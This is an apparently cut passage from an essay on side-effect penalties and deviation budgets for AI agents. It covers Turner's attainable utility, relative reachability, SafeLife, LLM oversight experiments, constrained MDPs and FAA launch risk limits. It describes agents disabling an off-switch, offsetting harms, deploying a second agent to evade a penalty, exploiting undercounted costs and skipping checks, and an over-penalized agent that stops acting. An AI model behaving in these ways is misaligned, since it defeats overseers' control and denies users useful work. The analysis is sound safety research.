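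The penalty for gaining power is meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown. In one of Turner's examples, an agent expects with 95% probability that a person will switch it off, after which it could achieve nothing. Disabling the switch would raise its attainable utility on all three measured goals from 0 to 1 in those cases, an average change of 0.95. With a unit of 0.5, the penalty is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 units, and the budget is one unit. No task score can outweigh a penalty above the budget, so the agent does not disable the switch.

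Turner also argued that every useful action is penalized, because an action that changes the agent's ability to reach its own goal also changes its ability to reach at least one other goal on the full list. A reader found the proof unclear and supplied a simpler one, using a goal that scores 1 for every history that begins with the action and 0 for every history that begins with doing nothing. But such a goal exists for harmless actions too, so the result doesn't show whether the size of a penalty is sensible.

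### Relative reachability and the hundred vases

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind developed a measure closely related to Turner's. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it, and shows that each can go wrong on its own.

The simplest distance is unreachability, meaning how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

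Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states of the world:

relative reachability = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty based on R grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion. Suppose a room holds 100 vases that the agent can break but never mend, and nothing else in it matters. If R counts only whether a state is reachable at all, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. The penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase, 3/4 for two, and almost exactly 1 for all hundred, about twice the penalty for one. Attainable utility with one equally weighted goal per vase would penalize breaking all hundred a hundred times as much as breaking one. The two measures therefore weigh the same damage very differently, although neither explicitly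 assigns penalties to particular kinds of damage.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the choices on gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and averaged each result over 20 runs. In one gridworld, the agent could still move a box after pushing it right, but pushing it down wedged it in a corner. Unreachability gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and under every baseline the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner. With either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the safe route.

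The other two worlds tested the baseline. When the researchers measured change from the starting state, both of the better distance measures led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was an irreversible change. When they measured change from a world in which the agent had never acted, many versions produced what they call offsetting. The agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected the reward, then put it back to break, since it would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, as Turner does, removed both problems.

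For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a safety score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show how each design performs with a well-chosen weight, but the designers of a real agent would not have such a score when choosing one.

The ban on offsetting also has a drawback. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which would let the wind knock over a vase. If the penalty counts predicted effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Similarly, an agent in the database migration that restored a table it had deleted by mistake would recover none of its budget, and the restoration would use up more units because it changes what the agent can do. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that allows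 good offsetting and prevents bad offsetting.

### Random goals in five small worlds

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) dropped both the paperclip and the budget from the method. It divides the penalty by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a fixed weight λ, and subtracts that from the reward. This penalizes the agent at each step but doesn't limit the total, so the experiments that follow test the unit and not the cap.

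The team used five gridworlds in which the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent scored 1 for finishing the task and −2 for causing the side effect, though it never observed the −2. The 30 measured goals were generated at random, without reference to crates or people.

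The full method gave the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of them. Relative reachability failed in the off-switch and vase worlds. A version of Turner's method that penalized only lost ability failed in the off-switch world, because an agent loses no ability by avoiding shutdown. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others.

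The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every attainable utility to zero. The penalty therefore counted finishing the job as the largest possible loss, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

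### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. In their paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they called relative reachability and attainable utility promising, but said both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns that did not affect the reward. Computing attainable utility for many goals would have taken too much computation in a world with billions of states, so the team used a single, automatically generated goal. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to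 compress the agent's observations into one number. The goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and 3.9 million more learning the real task under a slowly rising penalty.

The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
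|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, did better on side effects in the second and third tasks. But the agent earned less reward with it in every task, and usually none in the last, where cells changed on their own.

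These results are the best evidence that the unit can work without a list of harms, but the team tested the agents only in the worlds they had trained in, and green patterns are only one kind of damage. Using four or eight goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers and fits poorly with the idea that more goals give a fairer measure of impact. The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the weight. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made them more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

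### A test with language models in 2026

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the formula to agents built on language models. They replaced attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total absolute difference between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a safe default. They also let the weight change during the task:

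new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target)

A harmful action raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it, and η sets the step size. Under the method's assumptions, including that there is a default action that does no harm, the average loss settles at or below the target.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure, the main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Without oversight, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54. With a target rate of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the average reward to 49. In a second game with the same target, the violation rate fell from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward also fell by about a quarter. In a test on software repairs, the results were similarly close to the targets.

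They also compared the adjustable weight with Turner's fixed one in a gridworld where the agent could harm animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. The figures come from example runs of 70 steps.

| Season | Method | Harm | Squares visited | Longest wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | fixed weight | 88 | 34 | 24 |
| Summer | adjustable weight | 61 | 24 | 14 |
| Winter | fixed weight | 19 | 19 | 33 |
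| Winter | adjustable weight | 55 | 36 | 12 |

Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm the correct trade for more exploration. But the adjustable weight led to slightly more harm over the two seasons, 116 against 107, which matters to anyone who wants to cap the total. A target rate also permits more total harm the longer a task lasts, and they say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. This version works with language models partly because it no longer measures lost options alone and uses scores for honesty or harm, which are human judgments about value.

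### Exchange rates hidden in the goals

The choice of goals determines how much each deviation counts against the budget. Suppose the company in the database migration measures impact by three goals: serving active customers, reporting current sales, and auditing old accounts. Deleting the 12,000 old records lowers the auditing score from 1 to 0, which adds a full point to the measured impact. If the company replaces the auditing goal with sending a newsletter, the same deletion adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest adding weights learned from human feedback, which would set how much each lost state counts. Lindner and colleagues likewise argue that a deviation measure needs some notion of value, since an agent's effects can be good or neutral as well as bad.

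Turner answers that which goals are used hardly matters for a capable agent, because nearly all goals depend on the same things, such as energy, time and freedom to act. The results with random goals in the gridworlds and a single learned goal in SafeLife partly support this. The argument is most convincing for power and resources. It is less convincing for something like a few thousand old invoices, which give an agent almost no power but whose loss may matter a great deal to the company's auditors.

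### Sizing the unit

If making a paperclip had a large effect, the penalty for every other action would look small by comparison. Turner therefore suggests using as the unit the smallest nonzero penalty among, say, 50 similar actions, and keeping the smallest value ever recorded. This errs toward caution, but one very low estimate could put every useful action over budget. An early critic described an agent whose overseers fully accept the paperclip machine but become slightly more likely to switch the agent off after anything else it does. Those slight changes could far exceed the unit, and the agent would do nothing. The critic doubted that any measure could be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do useful work.

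Impact measures have a similar problem in chaotic environments. Lindner and colleagues point out that if small movements can change the weather, almost every action has a large measured impact. A strict penalty keeps the agent from acting at all, while a loose one may not distinguish a hurricane from ordinary changes in the weather.

Turner advises starting with a small N and raising it until the agent does something useful, which avoids having to know the right budget in advance. However, nobody knows what an increase will permit until they have made it, and people who want more work from the agent will be tempted to keep raising N.

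### Acting through another agent

The penalty measures what the agent can do, as a stand-in for what people can do, but the two can differ. In Turner's example of a stolen television, the thief could easily return it, but the owner can't make that happen.

One critic of the 2018 proposal imagined an agent that releases a second agent to carry out a catastrophic plan, while the first agent's observations stay the same as if it had done nothing. If the second agent obeyed the first, the first would have gained power and the penalty would increase. The loophole therefore works only if the second agent pursues the main goal while keeping the first agent's measured abilities at their old level. Turner replied with an extra rule that blocks any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. Turner's reasoning was that such tricks need at least one step taken only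 to reduce the penalty. Turner expected the rule to work but did not prove it, and thought more such tricks probably existed.

### Skipped checks

Skipping the restore test incurs no penalty because the baseline is doing nothing. Running the test might incur one. If it reveals a broken backup that the agent can then repair, the agent becomes better able to restore the data, and the penalty counts that gain.

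Replacing the baseline with the planned step would help, and Overman and Bayati's version already allows any designated action as the baseline. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the backup is broken, and that running the test would lead to a repair. The attainable utility of "restore last night's data" is then 1.00 after the planned test and 0.95 after skipping it, so the charge for skipping is 0.05, or 5 units at the scale of the robot example. But the charge still reflects only the expected loss of ability. It would be almost zero for skipping a check that almost always passes, even if the overseers rely on that check to know whether they can trust the agent.

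### Turner's later view

Turner later wrote that the 2018 proposal had failed to communicate its key insight, and that summing over all possible goals was a mistake because it distracted from the main point. The revised argument is that an agent usually has a reason to harm people only when doing so gives it more power to reach its own goal, so the penalty should fall on that gain in power. Turner estimated a 65% chance that some version of the method would solve side-effect problems for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, for agents below human ability, and a 25% chance that there is a simple formula that would avoid catastrophes.

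Turner has since added a more basic warning that a reward function does not describe what a trained agent wants. Reward changes a system during training, but the resulting agent may not weigh rewards and penalties when it acts. Subtracting a penalty during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to a budget. A gate outside the agent could compute the penalty and enforce the limit, but it would need good estimates of what the agent could still achieve after each action. Those estimates are much harder to get for a company's live systems than for a grid of squares.

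## A separate budget for each kind of deviation

Chen's loss estimates and Turner's choice of goals are both used to convert unlike deviations into one unit, and both are hard to check. With separate budgets, machine-hours, skipped steps and deletions each have their own limit, so no conversion is needed.

### Why keep the limits apart

The main advantage of separate budgets is that nobody has to defend an exchange rate between kinds of deviation, such as how many machine-hours a skipped test is worth. In the database migration, the finance team could allow 25 extra machine-hours because that is what remains of the month's computing budget. The database administrators could allow two skipped tests because they have time to run two by hand on Monday.

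Some resources also cannot replace each other at any exchange rate. For example, an agent that has saved $500 on computing can't use it at midnight to buy an hour from the only engineer who understands the backups. Bhati proposes separate budgets for cost, reliability and human attention, but does not test the idea.

Separate limits also limit the damage from scoring mistakes. Suppose overseers set a single budget of 100 points but count each deletion at half its proper value. An agent that uses the whole budget on deletions causes 200 points of damage. With a separate limit of 40 points for deletions, the same mistake allows at most 80 points of damage, and the agent cannot use points left over from machine-hours to delete more. This protection matters most with capable agents, because the harder an agent searches for ways to finish a task using fewer points, the more likely it is to find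 whatever the overseers have undercounted.

With separate budgets, an overseer can also see which kind of deviation exceeded its limit. "Deletions: 50 of 40" is more informative than "total: 101 of 100". An itemized ledger could add the same detail to a single budget, but the alarm might still come too late, as in the earlier tally, which stopped the agent only after the records were gone.

### The formal model

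The standard model for this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version adds a cost for each kind of deviation and a limit for each cost:

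maximize E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ Bₖ for every kind k

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, cₖ is the deviation of kind k that the action causes, and Bₖ is the limit for that kind. The sums run over the whole task, and E is the average over possible runs. Different kinds of deviation are never added together, so each kind can keep its own unit.

Because the limits apply to averages, a single run can far exceed them. A policy with a 1% chance of deleting 4,000 records deletes 40 on average, which satisfies a limit of 40. Overseers who want the limit to hold in every run need a gate that tracks what remains of each budget and blocks any action that could exceed it.

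The best policy may also involve chance. If skipping a slow test saves time and the limit is 0.4 skipped tests per run, the agent does best by skipping the test in a random 40% of runs. Random skipping would probably be hard to justify to a customer whose backup failed after the test was skipped.

The agent has no reason to reduce deviations that are already below their limits. If the limit is 25 extra hours, this model gives no penalty for using 24. Under lexical priority, the agent would instead favor the smallest possible deviation on the first criterion.

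### Exchange rates that nobody wrote down

Exchange rates come back in through the mathematics. A standard method, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces each limit with a charge λ per unit of deviation. With two limits, the agent maximizes

value − λ₁ × (deviation 1 − limit 1) − λ₂ × (deviation 2 − limit 2)

With the right charges, the agent gains nothing by exceeding the limits, even though it is now free to do so. A limit that makes no difference to what the agent does has a charge of zero, while the charge for a binding limit, one that holds the agent back, is its shadow price. The ratio of two shadow prices is the exchange rate between those two kinds of deviation.

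Suppose the company moves its data in batches of two types, with limits of 20 extra machine-hours and 8 skipped checks.

| | Value of work | Extra hours | Skipped checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful batch | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Quick batch | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The best plan is four careful batches and two quick ones. It uses exactly 20 hours and 8 skipped checks, and the work is worth 4 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 44.

If the company raises the limit on hours from 20 to 26, the best plan becomes six careful batches and one quick one, worth 50. The six extra hours add 6 to the plan's value, so an hour has a shadow price of 1. If the company instead raises the limit on skipped checks from 8 to 11, the best plan becomes three careful batches and four quick ones, worth 53. The three extra skipped checks add 9, so each has a shadow price of 3. At the original limits, one skipped check is therefore worth three machine-hours,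 although nobody at the company chose that rate.

The rate also depends on the work. If a quick batch were worth 11 instead of 8, the best plan would stay the same, but the shadow prices would be 0.5 for an hour and 5 for a skipped check. The same two limits would then imply a rate of ten hours per check. If the company set the limit on skipped checks at 25, the agent would run ten quick batches and skip 20 checks, so the limit would no longer bind and the shadow price of a skipped check would be zero.

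Critics can conclude that separate budgets still contain exchange rates, and that these are inconsistent. But a shadow price measures how much work a limit prevents, not how bad the deviation is. A single budget requires a judgment about harm before the task starts, while shadow prices follow from limits that people may have set for other good reasons. This defense weakens once someone calculates the prices, because a manager who knows that skipping one more check would allow 3 more points of work, and still refuses, has decided that the check is worth at least that much.

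Charges alone also cannot replace the limits. With charges of 1 per hour and 3 per skipped check, the charges total 4 + 3 = 7 for a careful batch and 2 + 6 = 8 for a quick batch, exactly what each is worth, so the agent would be indifferent between running six batches and sixty. In practice, software often finds the charges by adjusting them step by step, much as Overman and Bayati adjust their single weight.

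The example also shows that pooling at the wrong rate can let the agent skip more checks than it should. If the company combined the two limits into one budget of 28 and counted an hour and a skipped check as equal, the agent would run seven quick batches. It would produce work worth 56 instead of 44, using 14 hours and skipping 14 checks. The six hours it saved would allow six more skipped checks. A pooled budget gets more work done, as its supporters argue, but here the gain comes from a rate that nobody has justified.

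### The counting problem

With separate budgets, splitting one category into two increases the total allowance, regardless of any exchange rate. Suppose a company limits skipped steps to 25 points, and someone then divides the category into skipped tests and skipped notifications, with 25 points each. The agent may now use 50 points on skipped steps, although nobody decided that skipping steps had become more acceptable. Merging two categories under one of the old limits reduces the total allowance.

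Dividing the old allowance between the new categories keeps the total at 25, but it penalizes an agent whose deviations all fall into one category. Sixteen points of skipped tests would fit the original limit but exceed the new limit of 12.5. An overall cap would also limit the total, but calculating that total requires exchange rates between the categories. Anyone who uses separate budgets therefore needs a reason for treating two deviations as different kinds.

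The same thing happens with time. If the limits apply to each task, dividing one migration into three tasks triples every allowance.

### Agents with several budgets

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, use separate limits for agents built on language models. They distinguish the computing an agent uses from the costs its actions cause, such as money, time and inventory. At each turn, the costs of its actions form a vector, a list with one number for each kind of cost. Each kind has its own limit:

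total of cost d over all turns ≤ B⁽ᵈ⁾ for every kind d

In the Warehouse test, the agent manages a company's stock for 24 weeks, over 12 turns. It has budgets for dollars, weeks and storage, with storage counted in item-weeks (one item kept for one week). The budgets affect each other. Holding more stock raises revenue but uses more storage, and borrowing provides cash now but has to be repaid later.

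The experiment tested whether models can estimate how much budget they still need. The researchers first had each model complete the tasks without a budget limit and recorded the costs. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, prompted the same model either to give a range for the remaining cost or to label the task impossible. For Warehouse, they set targets so that only half were reachable.

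| Model | Ranges containing the true cost | Feasibility score, first turn | Feasibility score, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 42.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.9% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 24.7% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 33.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.3% | 41.0% | 60.8% |

The feasibility score gives equal weight to recognizing reachable and unreachable targets. With half the targets reachable, a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3%, and the two Claude models did no better on the first turn.

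The models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, which is the more dangerous error. This held in all 20 combinations of model and environment, across four test environments. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run once the model predicted that it could not succeed saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

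Accuracy also differed between budgets. The models usually predicted storage use better than a simple projection from the average rate so far, but for money the projection was often as good. Overseers might therefore need a different safety margin for each budget, which is easier to set when the budgets are separate.

Newer models have replaced these five. The results cover only resources, not skipped checks or deletions. The models also worked without limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept to any. Still, it suggests that something outside the agent should track its use of each budget.

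### Three limits for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, has tried both separate limits and a single combined limit on the same three hazards. Debris can hit people, toxic propellant can drift over them, and the pressure wave from an explosion can injure them at a distance, for example by breaking windows. The agency measures each hazard in expected casualties. A risk of 30 per million means a million identical launches would cause 30 casualties on average.

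In 2000, the agency proposed a limit of 30 per million for the three hazards combined, and commenters objected that this was too low. The agency thought a limit on the total would be ideal but had no launch history to justify a higher one. In 2006 it set the old limits of 30 for each hazard, which raised the permitted total from the proposed 30 to 90.

According to the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, the agency also doubted that it could add the hazards, because they injure people in different ways and each estimate used its own cautious assumptions. For a blast, the cautious assumption is that everyone is indoors, where flying glass could hit them, while for a toxic release it is that some people are outdoors. Adding the two estimates can therefore count the same person as both indoors and outdoors.

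The table shows how the rules apply to different launches. The launches in the second and third rows have almost the same total, but only one met the old limits.

| Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total per million | Old rule | 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | fails | passes |
| 29 | 29 | 29 | 87 | passes | passes |
| 86 | about 0 | about 0 | 86 | fails | passes |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 149 | fails | passes after rounding |
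| 92 | 9 | 50 | 151 | fails | fails |

The third row is a real launch, a Falcon 9 rocket that SpaceX flew in December 2015 with ORBCOMM-2 satellites. Its first stage was to fly back to Cape Canaveral, which no orbital rocket of its kind had been licensed to do before. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), the Air Force first calculated a risk of 118 per million. Evacuating visitors, press and other non-essential people lowered it to 86. Of those 86, 76 came from the ascent and the flight back, 7 from passing over Europe, and less than 3 from disposing of the upper stage.

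Almost all of the risk came from debris, so the launch had nearly three times the debris risk allowed under the old limit but used little of its allowances for toxic release and blast. The agency allowed the launch provided that the total risk stayed within 100 and that toxic release and blast each stayed within 30. In effect, the waiver let the unused allowances offset the excess debris risk, which the written rule did not permit.

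### One limit for the total

In 2016, the agency replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million on their sum. It argued mainly that the number of people a launch might seriously injure matters more than how the injuries happen. In the Federal Register's example, the old rule allowed a launch at 30, 30 and 30 per million but rejected one at 31, 0 and 0.

The common unit was an injury of at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which emergency medical staff use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). This unit makes it possible to add harm from debris to harm from toxic gas, but it still contains an exchange rate, because a level 3 ("serious") injury counts the same as an unsurvivable one. The rate is easier to accept here than it would be for an agent's deviations, since all three hazards cause the same kind of harm.

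The agency had worried about cautious assumptions, so it recommended realistic ones. It added that conditions that increase one hazard usually reduce another, so most of the total tends to come from one hazard. Few launches would therefore have used the full 90 under the old rule. For a launch whose total came mostly from debris, the change raised the practical limit from 30 to 100.

The FAA followed the Air Force and NASA in choosing 100, the figure both had adopted in 2010. The Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 per hazard. Even at 100 casualties per million launches, 5,000 launches would cause half a casualty on average, so a record without casualties is weak evidence of whether 30 or 100 is the better limit. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA denied relying on a small number of successful launches. It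 cited the judgment of the Air Force and NASA, and a law that lets it regulate only as far as public safety requires.

Waivers were another reason for the new rule. By 2014, every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver of the collective limit, which in effect let it trade between budgets despite the ban. The agency expected the new rule to avoid 38 waivers over ten years, each of which would have taken the applicant about 1,700 to 2,400 hours of engineering work.

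### Rounding up to 149

The agency wrote the new limit to one significant digit, as 1 × 10⁻⁴ (100 per million), and rounds each total the same way. A total of 149 per million rounds down to 100 and passes, while 151 rounds up to 200 and fails.

ACTA, a company that analyzes launch risks, objected that this raised the effective limit to about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that its estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet accepted methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on the next flight. For a new rocket with two successful flights, the standard estimate of the chance of failure was 28%, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure was at least twice as high.

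That uncertainty is a good reason not to treat 100 and 149 as clearly different, but it doesn't explain why the doubt should favor the operator. A launch with a calculated risk of 149 might really have a risk of 75 or 300. ACTA suggested a limit of 90 per million, which would have admitted totals up to 95 after rounding. The agency refused because it thought this would still imply too much precision. Rounding also moves the sharp cutoff seen in the database example from 100 to 150 rather than removing it.

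### Launch and reentry

When the agency combined the hazards, it also separated the limits for launch and reentry. Its earlier rule for vehicles that return to Earth set one debris limit of 30 for both phases together, because separate limits would have allowed a total of 60. The 2016 rule gave each phase its own limit of 100, so one mission may reach 200 before rounding.

The agency had several reasons to treat the phases separately. After reaching orbit, the operator checks the vehicle's systems and then decides whether to bring it down. A different company may control the reentry, and the return path generally puts different people at risk. The old rule also set a stricter limit on a launch if its vehicle would return, because part of the allowance had to be saved for reentry.

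ACTA supported separate assessments but pointed out a gap between them. If the vehicle fails its check, it stays in orbit until it falls uncontrolled. The FAA agreed that neither budget covers this risk, because by law it can license only deliberate reentries. Dividing a total into categories can therefore leave some harm outside all of them.

How a flight is classified affects its limit. SpaceX's early Starship flights from Texas came close to orbit without reaching it, so they counted as suborbital under the rule and had a single limit of 100 from liftoff to landing. SpaceX asked for two separate limits. In July 2024 the agency agreed to 100 for each phase, or 200 in total, because it found the path was more like an orbital one (Federal Register, 2024).

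The original justification for two budgets did not fit this case well, since Starship came down without a separate decision to leave orbit. The agency had a better argument, which compared this flight with one that reached orbit. SpaceX would have been entitled to two budgets for an orbital flight, but a failure in orbit could have brought Starship down almost anywhere along its path. The agency put the risk of such a random reentry at 40 to 50 times the limit of 100 per million. Without the waiver, SpaceX would have had a larger allowance for the more dangerous flight.

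The same problem can hurt operators. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), from an FAA advisory group of industry and government members, objects that the agency began counting risks to ships outside launch and landing areas toward the total without raising the limit. Some launches that qualified before may no longer qualify. The committee also considered an annual risk budget for the whole industry but could not agree on it. The current limits apply to each flight, so the permitted yearly total grows with the number of launches. A hundred launches a year, each at 0.0001 expected casualties, would add up to 0.01 expected casualties a year.

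### What the current rule keeps separate

Since March 2026, the FAA has issued all launch and reentry licenses under a newer set of rules called Part 450 (FAA, 2026). Its limits for launches combine a sum with separate budgets (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*).

| Who or what is at risk | Quantity limited | Limit per million |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | expected casualties from all three hazards | 100 |
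| Workers at neighboring operations, as a group | expected casualties from all three hazards | 200 |
| Any one member of the public | chance of becoming a casualty | 1 |
| Any one neighboring worker | chance of becoming a casualty | 10 |
| Aircraft | chance of being hit by dangerous debris | 1 |
| Critical assets | chance of losing their function | 1,000 |
| Critical payloads | chance of losing their function | 100 |

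The figure for the public as a whole leaves out neighboring workers and people in aircraft. The same limits apply separately to reentry.

The individual limit prevents too much of the total risk from falling on one person. Without it, a risk of 100 per million could fall entirely on someone living near the launch site. The total would be acceptable, but that person's risk would be 100 times the individual limit. No exchange rate between hazards would solve this, because adding up casualties does not show who bears the risk.

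By 2014, the agency had repeatedly waived the collective limit for launches but had never waived the individual limit. It refused the one request it considered to waive the individual limit, explaining that operators can almost always reduce the risk to an individual by reasonable means. In the formal model's terms, the collective limit had a high shadow price and the individual limit a low one.

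The rule also requires protection against some very harmful failures even when they are unlikely. For each phase of flight, the operator must protect people in areas it does not control against a "high consequence event". One way is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Suppose a rocket has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a failure that would cause 0.5 casualties on average. Its expected casualties are 0.0001 × 0.5, or 50 per million, within the limit of 100 per million. But if the failure happened, the expected casualties would be 0.5, or 500 times the 0.001 threshold. The operator would then need a system for aborting the flight, or a record of reliability that the agency accepts.

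The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee considers this unworkable for reentry. Because the calculation ignores how unlikely a failure is, even a very reliable vehicle can exceed the threshold just by flying over people. Destroying a returning capsule would scatter debris and could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. In the agency's example, proving reliability would take 87,000 flights without a failure, but the agency had licensed only 54 reentries. As a result, operators routinely ask for waivers or other exceptions.

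The committee instead proposes requiring such events to be "extremely remote". Launch companies on the committee would benefit from the change, but the practical objections are serious. The new test would also take probability into account again, so an operator could make up for a deadlier failure by making it rarer. The current threshold on harm given failure does not allow this.

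## Irreversible effects first

Lexical priority is stricter than the FAA's threshold on harm if a failure occurs, because it allows no trade-offs against irreversible effects. Machine-hours, skipped steps and the value of the work matter only when an agent's options are equally likely to cause such effects.

### What a review can still correct

Suppose an engineer reads the log of the database migration. The agent left out the inactive customers, so the engineer spends an afternoon moving them. The agent also skipped the restore test, so the engineer runs it. But the engineer cannot recover the 12,000 deleted records.

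Charges have the same problem. If the overseers charged too little for a skipped test, a review can reveal the error in time to run the test and raise the charge, but raising the charge for a deletion protects only the next set of records. The main argument for keeping irreversible effects out of a shared account is that the agent could otherwise use whatever budget it saves on correctable deviations for one that nobody can correct.

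The rule is often easy to follow, because an agent can copy records before deleting them or save an email as a draft. It is harder to defend when the effects are trivial. Nobody can recall a routine email once the customer has read it, and an agent that put avoiding every such effect ahead of all its work would do nothing. Supporters therefore have to say which irreversible effects are serious enough to count, which requires some of the same judgments of severity as a single budget.

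### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for treating irreversible actions differently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, waiting keeps a choice open while new information arrives. Economists call this benefit option value, or more precisely quasi-option value.

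In an invented example with two periods, a company can delete its old records now or keep them until next quarter. Deleting them now saves $50 in storage this quarter and $100 next quarter. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for the records next quarter, which would make them worth $800. Otherwise they are worth nothing.

| Choice | This quarter | Next quarter | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
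| Delete now | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Keep for both quarters | $0 | 0.1 × $800 | $80 |
| Keep, then delete without waiting for the auditor | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Keep, then decide once the auditor has announced | $0 | 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $800 | $170 |

A company that ignored the coming announcement would delete the records now. By waiting for it, the company gains $20 on average. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, expresses the difference as a tax on acting early. Leaving out interest, the tax is the chance of regretting the action times the loss in that case:

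0.1 × ($800 − $100) = $70

Deleting now brings only $50 this quarter, which is less than the tax, so the company should wait. The company in this example has no special dislike of risk, so the tax comes entirely from the chance to learn something before deciding.

If deleting now saved $80 this quarter instead of $50, the total would be $180 and the company should delete at once. Option value therefore supports a premium on irreversible actions, which is a weaker rule than strict priority. A single budget could include the $70 as an extra charge.

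The premium also has conditions. Graham-Tomasi notes that the prospect of learning makes no difference if nothing the company could learn would make it regret the action, so holding deletions for a review that nobody carries out brings no benefit. Waiting must also leave both choices open. If the old server will be wiped on Friday, leaving the records there is irreversible too.

Economists have debated how far the result extends beyond simple models like this one. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) still treated part of that question as unresolved in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized. However, the effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

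Justifying strict priority rather than a premium takes a further argument, and the best available one is practical. To calculate the $70, the company had to know the chance that the records would matter and how much they would then be worth. An overseer rarely knows either figure for an agent's actions. When the figures are guesses, refusing an action outright may do less harm than setting the wrong premium. But that depends on how much useful work the refusal prevents, which is also hard to estimate.

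### Ranking by ordered lists

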